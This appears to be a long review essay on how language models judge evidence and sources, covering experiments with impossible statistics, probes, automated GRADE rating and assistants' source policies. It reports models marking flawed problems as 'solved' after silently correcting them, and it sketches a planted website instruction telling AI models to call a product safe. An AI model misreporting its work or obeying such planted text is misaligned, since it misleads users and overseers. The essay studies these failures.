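A source with a good name and record may still send figures that can't be right, and a reader who checks the figures will notice the error regardless of who sent them. The first large test of what content sways a model, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), measured which web pages' answers models adopt, not whether models notice such errors. Wan, Wallace and Klein had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. Five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, read one page for each answer and chose between them using only the pages' text. A page's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model gave that page's answer, averaged over both orders of presenting the pages.

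Relevance to the question mattered most. When Wan and colleagues added a line at the top of a page stating that the text was about the question, models favored the page more often. Adding scientific references, technical language or a more objective tone either had no effect or made models favor the page less often.

Wan and colleagues saw this as a gap between models and people, who often take references as a sign of quality. But they had a language model add the references without changing the content, so the references added no evidence and some may not have existed. It was therefore reasonable for the models to ignore the references, but not to favour a page because it stated its topic.

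Later work has changed this picture by showing that naming the source affects what convinces models, and that newer models also respond strongly to descriptions of how someone arrived at a figure. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, and did not isolate such descriptions. Schuster and colleagues point out that work of this kind studies what convinces models but not whose evidence convinces them.

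### An interval that is too narrow

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed six models in a work conversation and asked each for a single estimate. In one conversation, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay. A senior partner, a bank, a client company and the firm's own analyst all give figures. The other conversations concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley varied who agreed with whom, and wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

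- a bare figure
- the figure with a sensible description of the method
- the same description with valid statistics
- the same description with impossible statistics
- the figure with technical jargon that does not suit the task
- the same jargon with statistics.

They measured how far the model followed the analyst with an index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

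Suppose the partner, the bank and the client give 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%, and the analyst gives 75%. A model that answers 46% has a reliance of 0, and one that answers 75% has a reliance of 1. A model that answers 66% has a reliance of 20/29, or about 0.69.

In the impossible version, the analyst reports 75% from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula for a sample of that size gives

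0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.75 ± 0.017

or 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval is nearly 60 times too narrow and would require about eight million accounts.

The flaws in the other two subjects take more knowledge to find. The disease analyst reports that a forecast based partly on wastewater has a correlation of 0.97 with clinical data, although measurement error in such data limits the correlation to about 0.75. The advertising analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003, the probability of a result at least that strong if the advertising had no effect. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that works by reshuffling them cannot produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. This last flaw is debatable because the analyst doesn't mention such a test in the message, and an ordinary calculation from the reported interval would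 give an even smaller p-value.

### Alone and in company

Pradhan and Goley first showed the models the analyst's message by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models found fault with every message, including the valid ones, so the useful measure is how often they named the actual flaw. They identified the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. Five of them identified the impossible correlation 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the p-value flaw more than 23% of the time.

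In the conversation, most of the increase in reliance came from the description of the method. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sensible description with valid statistics raised reliance by 0.445 on average compared with a bare figure. Unsuitable jargon added very little. Adding impossible statistics to a sensible description raised reliance about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

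The results behind that average differ greatly between subjects. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. If all four had equal weight, that share would be 25%.

| Model | Retention: method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics | Disease: method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
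| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should trust a claim backed by impossible statistics no more than the same claim without statistics. On the retention question, the first three models in the table met that standard almost exactly. A stricter reader would also doubt the description of the method, since someone who invents an interval may have invented the 2,400 accounts.

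The models failed most clearly on the disease question. All six gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one, even though five usually recognised the problem when they saw the message alone. The advertising question is weaker evidence that models fail to use an ability they have, because they rarely caught that flaw in the first place.

The models' written reasoning shows the same split. The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the narrow interval in 12% to 29% of the retention trials, but questioned the flaws in the other subjects less than 7% of the time. Even when they questioned the interval, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of cases. In one trial, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous".

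A model might move its estimate towards a precise number even if it rates the analyst as unreliable, so Pradhan and Goley also asked which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate. In the retention conversation, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics and 52% with impossible ones. In the disease conversation, it chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics and 100% with impossible ones.

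The two settings differed in their instructions as well as in the number of sources. The model's task was to act as a statistical reviewer when it worked alone, and to help a team combine estimates when it was in the conversation. Some of the drop in detection may come from that change of task.

Disclosing a conflict of interest changed reliance by only 0.018 on average, although such conflicts come first among the historians' questions about good faith. The disclosures were indirect. The retention analyst, for instance, mentions having used the same model when first bringing in the deal. A plain statement of who profits might have had more effect.

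Langlois and Seignobos warned that precise detail gives a narrative an illusory appearance of truth, and the disease results fit that warning closely. However, jargon that made no sense for the task barely influenced the models. A historian usually can't test a chronicle's invented speeches and numbers from the page alone, but a reader can check the false interval against the sample size in the analyst's own message. Asking whether the analyst had enough data for the inference, one of the historians' questions about accuracy, would reveal the error.

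### Signals inside the models

Pradhan and Goley used probes on the two open models, Qwen and OLMo, to study what the models represented internally. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to distinguish two kinds of input using a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes the input. If a probe trained on the retention conversation also works on the disease conversation, the model probably represents the difference in a general way. A probe's score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

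| What the probe had to separate, in a subject it had not trained on | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible method from unsuitable jargon, in the conversation | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, message alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, in the conversation | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Both models therefore had a general signal for whether a passage reads like sound analysis. The signal for impossible numbers transferred between subjects when the message appeared alone, but performed at roughly chance when the message appeared among other sources.

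The middle row overstates how well the models did. Some probes got the answers backwards in a new subject, and the scores reverse those answers and count them as successes. So even with the message alone, the models had no single marker for "impossible", and the probes may partly have picked up differences in the digits. Some information did remain when the message appeared with other text, since a probe trained and tested on the retention conversation still separated OLMo's two versions almost perfectly. But the probes could not find a pattern common to all three subjects.

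A probe can show that a model holds information without showing that the model uses it. Pradhan and Goley therefore scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's words and restored it one layer at a time, to see which layers brought back the original estimate. In Qwen, the valid and impossible versions produced nearly identical curves. They switched off written reasoning for this test, so the result describes only how the model responds without reasoning first. But the models also favoured impossible statistics when they could reason first.

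### Three prompts

If models can find a flaw but don't look for it, an instruction to look might be enough. Pradhan and Goley tested three instructions. The first was to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, and it had no meaningful effect. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and it lowered reliance on valid statistics in all six models, by 0.03 to 0.17. The third was to apply a checklist of specific tests and give less weight to any source that failed one. The tests were whether the precision fits the sample size, whether a correlation exceeds known limits, and whether the method suits the study.

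| Model | Reliance with impossible statistics, before → after checklist | Reliance with valid statistics, before → after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

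With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that became warier of impossible statistics also became warier of valid ones. That is true of the first three models, but the checklist worked better overall than this conclusion implies, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in valid statistics.

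Several things could explain why sound evidence suffered. The reviews of single messages showed that models tend to find problems when they look for them. Under the checklist, the model must also mark down a source that fails any one of three tests. If each test wrongly fails a sound message 10% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, 27% of sound messages will fail at least one. And a model with no general sense of which numbers are possible has to work out each case, which it may not do even when prompted to.

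The other three models trusted valid statistics more, and two of them also trusted impossible ones more. Perhaps the analyst gained because no other source offered any statistics to check. The experiment has no true retention rate, so it can't show which level of reliance was right.

Instructions sometimes work. Zhang and colleagues got two Qwen models to act on track records by adding a weighting principle, but those records were already written out in the prompt. The checklist, by contrast, requires the model to do a calculation before it has anything to weigh.

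### Handing a model a professional checklist

This matters for anyone who wants to prompt a model with the GRADE domains or the historians' questions, because some items on such lists take a reported number as their starting point. Suppose the maker of the herbal product claimed that its 200-person trial put the extra risk of liver injury at zero, give or take 0.01 percentage points. A model that judged imprecision from the interval alone would not lower the trial's rating for imprecision, and the rating would rise from very low to moderate. GRADE's comparison of the number of participants with the optimal information size would catch the problem, but only if the model made that comparison.

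A developer should therefore test a checklist on sound evidence as well as flawed evidence, because a prompt that makes a model reject more bad studies may just make it more likely to reject any study.

Separating the checking from the weighing might work better. A program could recalculate every interval from the sample size, or the model could review each message alone and then combine them in a second request. The first step should pass on only specific errors and the calculations behind them, because these models also criticised valid messages. Pradhan and Goley tested neither arrangement.

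The researchers examined OLMo at four stages of post-training. The gap in the model's reliance between sensible methods and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest training models on material in which some premises are false and need checking, but they did not try this.

### Usable numbers and newer models

Models may fail to question an unsupported number because they can use it to complete the task. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small models arithmetic problems with an unsupported statement added to the question. One model, told that Jones was born in Ohio, replied that it had no financial information and could not give a total in dollars, but when told that Jones sold each item for $3, it calculated $42 without comment. Across the models, usable statements drew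 objections 8 to 30 percentage points less often than useless ones.

Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a price the user supplies is often simply polite, and nobody had told the models to rely only on the original problem. The same habit is riskier when the number comes from a web page. Madiraju also told one small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

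More recent models do much better on a related task. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a sound version and a flawed version, in which a changed value or assumption made the situation physically impossible. In one flawed problem, the data imply that the end of a beam lifts off its bed, but a gauge reading shows it pressed down. Without any warning that a problem might be flawed, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 flawed problems. Haiku 4.5, which was also in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, rejected two. Nearly all the models rarely rejected sound problems, so they were not rejecting problems indiscriminately.

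These problems had no competing sources, and the flaw made the question unanswerable. When an interval is impossible, a model can still use the estimate of 75%, and Madiraju's results suggest that this is harder to resist. Nobody has yet run Pradhan and Goley's conversations on the newest models.

A model can also notice a flaw without reporting it to the user in a useful form. In Yang and Wang's test, three recent models failed a total of 12 times to reject an impossible problem. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Software that read only that status would have passed the answer on. Yang and Wang retested four models, this time offering the status "flawed" and asking for the defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

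## Models that grade medical evidence

A trained assessor may need a full working day to rate one network of trials with GRADE, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Part of a rating is arithmetic, which a program does faster than a person and with fewer errors. The rest requires judging how investigators ran the studies and what matters to patients.

| Part of the rating | What software can calculate | What someone has to judge |
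|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High for randomised trials, low for other studies | Whether chance really decided who got the treatment |
| Risk of bias | The share of the pooled result that comes from high-risk studies | Which studies are high-risk |
| Imprecision | Whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and whether enough people took part | Which threshold matters to patients |
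| Inconsistency | How far the studies' results differ | Whether a difference in patients or doses explains it |
| Indirectness | Very little | Whether the studies' patients and treatments are close enough to those in the question |
| Publication bias | Whether small studies lean one way, if there are at least ten studies | Whether missing studies or weaker methods are the cause |
| Large effect | Whether the risk at least doubles or halves | Whether hidden differences between people could produce it |

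The registry's rating for the herbal product was very low or moderate, depending on whether its analysis accounted for illness before the first dose. If someone answered that question wrongly, a program could do all the arithmetic correctly and still give a rating that was two levels off.

### Tools that follow rules

URSE, a rule-based tool, rated evidence from 115 Cochrane reviews and matched the human raters 63.2% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

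κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means they matched no more often than that, and 1 means they always agreed. URSE's kappa was 0.44, which implies an expected agreement of about 34%. The human raters in the GRADE studies scored between 0.49 and 0.72 with one another once they used the system, though those studies did not all use the same statistic. URSE therefore did somewhat worse than a second trained person.

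*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is building. The developers wrote decision rules for each domain, based on the group's guidance, and had GRADE experts validate them. The rules cover ordinary comparisons and network meta-analyses. The developers have a first version and are evaluating its rules and interface before they ask the working group for formal approval. They plan to add generative AI later.

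The project's stated principles include human oversight and transparency, so GRADErater is meant to support reviewers, not replace them. Explicit rules help because a reviewer who disagrees with a rating can find the rule that produced it. But oversight works only if reviewers sometimes disagree, and a tired reviewer who sees "moderate" already filled in may accept it.

### Judging bias in a single trial

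A language model might help most with the risk-of-bias domain, because someone has to read each trial to assess it. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave ChatGPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials and compared its verdicts with the published verdicts of Cochrane reviewers. The prompt, which they had chosen using 25 other trials, listed seven kinds of bias and told the model to rate a trial high-risk overall if it was high-risk for any of them.

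| Reviewers' verdict | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: uncertain | ChatGPT: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 |

The two agreed on 38 of the 75 trials, or 50.7%. Chance alone would have produced 37.1% agreement, so kappa was (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371), or about 0.22. A program that called every trial high-risk would have matched the reviewers on 53 trials, or 71%, but its kappa would have been 0, so percentage agreement alone is a poor way to judge such tools.

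When ChatGPT disagreed with the reviewers, it was usually too lenient, giving the more favorable verdict in 30 of 37 cases. This may be partly because the reviewers could read the whole report, and often the trial's protocol, while ChatGPT saw only the methods section. That section seldom includes how many patients dropped out or which planned outcomes the researchers later left out of the paper.

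ChatGPT and the Cochrane reviews agreed 78.7% of the time on whether the randomisation was sound, with a kappa of 0.54. Rose and colleagues think this is because randomisation can be assessed more objectively than the other domains. They also mention that ChatGPT may have seen the Cochrane reviews in training and remembered some of the verdicts. When they asked ChatGPT for the overall verdict again in a new chat, the verdict changed for about a quarter of the trials. A rule-based program would always give the same answer to the same inputs.

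Human reviewers are not consistent either. Rose and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement between reviewers ranged from 16% to 81%. They argue that ChatGPT could still save work by replacing one of the two people who normally assess each trial, with another person settling disagreements. Two people who agree 81% of the time need 2.19 human assessments per trial, and one person with ChatGPT would need 1.49. But this calculation measures labour and not quality, since even a model that never agreed with the person would reduce the total to 2. If the person and the model made the same error, nobody would check it.

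### Asking a model for the whole rating

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked two OpenAI models to rate the overall quality of medical evidence. They had GPT-4o turn each of 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews into a clinical question, an answer and one of five labels for the quality of the evidence. The tested models saw only the question. GPT-5 gave the right label 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. Random choice would give 20% if the five labels were equally common.

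This tests memory more than grading, because the models were not given any studies to read. A model that scored badly might still grade the evidence well after reading it. The labels are also imperfect. Wang and Chen checked 100 of the generated questions and answers by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the abstract.

The errors suggest that the models have trouble identifying weak evidence. When the review found too little evidence to answer the question, GPT-5 detected this only 37% of the time. It was even worse at detecting when randomised trials and observational studies disagreed.

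The models did better with recommendations from the American Heart Association, which grades the evidence behind each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged just over 4.1 for recommendations based on several randomised trials and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order is right, but half a point is a small difference between the best evidence and the worst. A doctor who saw a 3.7 would probably not guess that the recommendation was based on expert opinion. The wording may also have helped the models, since calling a test "reasonable" is already weaker than telling doctors to perform it.

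### What a model's activations reveal

A model might represent how strong the evidence is even when its answers don't reflect it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for this gap in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four had training in step-by-step reasoning.

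The study used 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade. Tayebi Arasteh converted the sources' different grades into GRADE's four levels. Each model processed one claim at a time, and a probe, the same kind of simple classifier that Pradhan and Goley used, predicted the grade from the model's internal activity at the last word. The probe was trained on 14,425 claims and given a final test on 3,093 others. Separately, Tayebi Arasteh prompted each model to state the grade, with either no examples or eight.

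| | Probe | Grade the model stated, no examples | With eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of claims graded correctly | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Median correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The models' stated grades were no better than guessing among four options. This result excludes the worst cases, because Tayebi Arasteh left out six models that could not produce usable grades without examples. The probe worked on every model and worked best on the smallest.

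The gap in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Because 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", a program that always gave that answer would have been slightly more accurate than the typical probe. The probes were also trained on thousands of graded examples from these sources, while the models were given eight at most. The correlations are better evidence of a difference, since always giving the same answer would not produce a correlation.

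The grades themselves are a bigger problem. More than 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically collects reports of randomised trials and scores their risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh called the best-scoring band of these trials "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". These grades rank single trials, whereas a GRADE rating covers all the studies of one outcome. The models also read only a sentence about each trial's findings. Even an expert who read that a drug lowered blood pressure in one trial could not tell from that sentence whether the researchers had concealed who would get the drug. The models may therefore have failed partly because they lacked the information needed to grade the trials.

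### Controls for wording and topic

If the finding doesn't describe the trial's methods, the probe must be using something else. To test whether it was using vocabulary, Tayebi Arasteh trained another classifier on word counts alone, without a language model. The scores below show how often a classifier ranks a claim with a given grade above one without it, averaged over the four grades. Guessing would score 50%.

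| Classifier and test | Score |
|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 78.9% |
| Probe, same mix of sources as in training | 71.8% |
| Probe, within a single source | 59.9% |
| Probe, on medical topics left out of training | 58.0% |
| Probe, on a grading system left out of training | 52.0% |

Word counts predicted the grade better than the probe did, and adding the models' activations to the word counts made the predictions worse. Once Tayebi Arasteh removed what the word counts could explain, the probe's remaining correlation with the grade was not significant in any of the 22 models. The probe did pick up more than a claim's length, hedging or word rarity, but apparently not more than its vocabulary as a whole.

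The probe's scores on new topics ranged from 39% for excessive drinking to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The high scores were on topics where all the claims came from one source, so the probe only had to identify the source. On a new grading system it did no better than guessing, which is strong evidence that it had not learned a general marker for well-supported claims.

Another control tested whether the probe was detecting truth instead of strength of evidence. These can differ, as they did for the study's 395 once-standard practices that seemed well supported until later trials overturned them. In a set of claims balanced so that grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance. However, nearly all the low-grade claims in that set came from one source and the high-grade claims from others. The probe told the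 grades apart 99.9% of the time there, probably by recognising the sources, so the test barely shows whether it was detecting strength of evidence.

Tayebi Arasteh also pushed the activations of six of the models along the grade direction while the models wrote. This changed their stated certainty no more than pushing in a random direction did.

The paper proposes using a probe to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The probe was right 70.6% of the time in the typical model, but flagging every claim would have been right 73% of the time because weak grades were so common. The probe can still help clinicians decide which claims to check first, though Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that a text classifier needing little compute would do this about as well.

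### What the gap could mean for training

The information already inside the model is mostly vocabulary. A little fine-tuning might teach the model to report it, and Tayebi Arasteh suggests this as one way to narrow the gap, but a model trained on these claims could learn to call evidence strong because it sounds like a guideline. The quality filters for training data make the same mistake.

Better training material would prevent a model from inferring the grade from a claim's wording. Tayebi Arasteh recommends claims with controlled paraphrases. The existing collection contained almost no near-identical claims with different grades, but a developer could write them. For example, "Liver injury was three times as common among users" might appear once with a registry that recorded everyone's health beforehand, where the correct grade would be moderate, and once with a registry that did not,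 where it would be very low. The model could grade both correctly only by reading how the researchers collected the data.

### Rewarding a model for better study types

In *Med-R3*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built levels of evidence into the training of a model that answers medical questions. The model can search a library of papers, textbooks, guidelines and encyclopedia entries as it reasons. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned the highest reward.

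Training had three stages. The first rewarded correct answers, sound reasoning and the habit of searching. The second added a reward for what the model found, and the third went back to rewarding only correct answers in the right format. In the second stage, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned each retrieved document a level e from 1 to 6, and the quality reward was the average of 7 − e:

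| Type of document | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review or meta-analysis | 1 | 6 |
| Randomised trial | 2 | 5 |
| Cohort study, which follows groups of people over time | 3 | 4 |
| Case-control study, which compares the pasts of people with and without a disease | 4 | 3 |
| Case series or case report | 5 | 2 |
| Expert opinion | 6 | 1 |

A second component rewarded the model for basing more of its reasoning on the documents. The levels DeepSeek-V3 assigned to 150 documents agreed well with those assigned by two clinical researchers. The weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.74.

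The full training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 28.7% to 56.0% over nine medical tests. The best competing method reached 50.0%. Most of the gain came from parts of the training other than the quality reward. When Lu and colleagues removed that reward, scores fell on all nine tests, and the average dropped by 1.8 points to 54.2%.

The tests measured whether the model's answers were correct, not whether it weighed evidence well. Two physicians examined 300 wrong answers from a larger model trained the same way. In 14%, the model had ignored high-quality evidence, and in 33% it had misread the evidence it found, for example by treating a correlation as a cause. One answer relied on an observational study from 2020 and overlooked a large randomised trial from 2023. Lu and colleagues blame a preference for recent papers, but that doesn't explain this example,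 because the trial was newer.

A reward based only on study type would teach a model bad habits. Suppose the model is searching for evidence about the herbal product, and its reward is the average score of the sources it retrieves. The maker's trial scores 5 points, the registry 4 and the doctor's post 2. Retrieving only the trial gives an average of 5, adding the registry lowers it to 4.5, and adding the post lowers it to 3.7. The model would get the highest reward by finding the maker's trial and stopping there, even though a GRADE reviewer would rate that trial very low and might rate the registry moderate.

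The formula also gives a careless trial as many points as a careful one. In Med-R3, the rewards for correct answers counteract these habits only when the training question has a known answer that depends on the neglected evidence. A reward closer to GRADE would score all the documents on one outcome together, and add points when a new study made the estimate more precise. It would also need the judgements about bias and relevance that are still hard to automate.

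### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026), whose medical search engine answers clinicians' questions, announced EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind its answers. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, explains the procedure in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are across sources, and how directly they apply to the question.

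| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question: randomised trials, rigorous reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Narrative reviews and expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
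| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

OpenEvidence says it built on GRADE, but its letter grades do not correspond to GRADE's levels. An A can mean that the evidence is as good as anyone could expect for that question, even if the answer remains uncertain. A well-run registry may earn an A, while GRADE would start it at low certainty. Grading this way is helpful for rare harms, but a doctor could mistake the A for high certainty.

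A strong recommendation in a guideline that uses GRADE does not always rest on strong evidence. Guidelines are also based on earlier studies, so a guideline and the trials behind it are not independent support for an answer that cites both.

Fierce Healthcare's account gives no figures for how often the letter grades match human ratings or how often A-grade answers hold up. OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point that it will improve with clinicians' help. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, says its main attraction is that it covers everyday questions that no one has formally appraised. Those questions have no expert ratings to compare its grades with, but an outside researcher could test it on questions that a Cochrane review has graded, after removing the review from the papers it can retrieve.

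### A few cited papers and a whole body of evidence

EvidenceGrade grades individual papers and also compares results across them. But it can compare only the papers it retrieves, whereas a GRADE reviewer tries to find every study of the question before rating any of them.

Grading papers separately can make evidence look too weak. Suppose five equally large trials each find the same benefit, 1.5 times its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance. A 95% confidence interval excludes zero only when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors away from it, so each trial looks inconclusive and a reviewer would mark it down for imprecision. Pooling the trials divides the standard error by √5, which raises the benefit to 3.4 standard errors, and the reviewer would not mark down the combined evidence for imprecision.

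A selection of papers can also make evidence look too strong. The published antidepressant trials looked far more favourable than the full set registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. If an assistant picked five published trials at random, there would be a 73% chance that all five looked positive, compared with a 3% chance that five picked at random from the agency's complete list would all be positive. The assistant's five papers would seem consistent and could all be randomised trials, but they would contain no sign of the 23 unpublished trials. An assistant that chose papers because they supported its answer would have an even more one-sided sample.

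## What deployed assistants are told about sources and how they perform

EvidenceGrade serves clinicians, but most people put their questions to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons behind its principles and apply them with judgement, instead of following rules mechanically. Both documents treat web pages and search results mainly as a security problem.

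### Authority and credibility

A source has authority if the assistant should follow its instructions, and credibility if the assistant should believe its claims. Many sources have only one of the two. A user who insists that the Earth is flat can tell the assistant what to do but has no credibility on the shape of the Earth. A registry of liver injuries is credible on its subject but has no authority over the assistant.

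The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other instructions, those of the developer who built the application, and those of the user. Search results, file attachments and quoted text have no authority, so the model should treat an order on a web page as information about the page. A user can delegate authority, for instance by asking the model to work on a software project that contains a file of instructions. OpenAI considers such a file more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". This warning is about following instructions on web pages. OpenAI still expects the model to search the web for facts and cite what it finds.

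Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. The spec now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three kinds of risk.

Anthropic takes the same position in its constitution. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should not simply follow them. Anthropic also warns Claude not to trust any information channel more than is warranted, and how much trust is warranted depends partly on who else can write to the channel.

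These rules protect a model against instructions planted in a source, but not against false claims. If the maker of the herbal product hides a line on its website telling AI models to call the product safe, a model that follows either document will ignore it. But the maker could replace that line with a claim that no user has ever suffered a liver injury, and rules about authority can't help the model decide whether to believe it.

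### What the documents offer on credibility

OpenAI wants its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", emphasizing the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where views differ, the model should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. OpenAI does not define a reliable source, and a view can be widely accepted but poorly supported, or the reverse. Historians would give little weight to a view's acceptance if most of the people who hold it got it from the same source.

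OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty is more concrete. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should hedge more when a mistake would harm the user more. It should use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "If my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. These phrases are easy to read, but like the historians' labels they have no stated probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration.

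One of OpenAI's examples shows how vague the phrase "reliable sources" is. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and reports "approximately 6,972,807" for January 2025, from the website Worldometer, which had adapted United Nations data. OpenAI rejects the answer 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, as probably out of date.

The two figures differ by 14%, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years, so a difference in date alone can't explain the gap. A historian would notice that one comes from a count and the other from a website's reworking of someone else's estimate, and would ask why they disagree. The best answer might give both. The approved figure is also given to the last person, although OpenAI tells the model elsewhere to round numbers it is unsure of.

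The October 2026 revision adds guidance on using context, including past conversations, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should weigh the usefulness of this material against the risk that it is outdated or easy to misread. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This resembles Langlois and Seignobos's rule that each statement needs its own examination, since the agent questions one line of an invoice from a supplier it otherwise pays without asking.

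Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Judgement may work better in cases the rules don't cover, but outsiders have less to test. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79%.

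### Audits by journalists

The largest audit of sourcing is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

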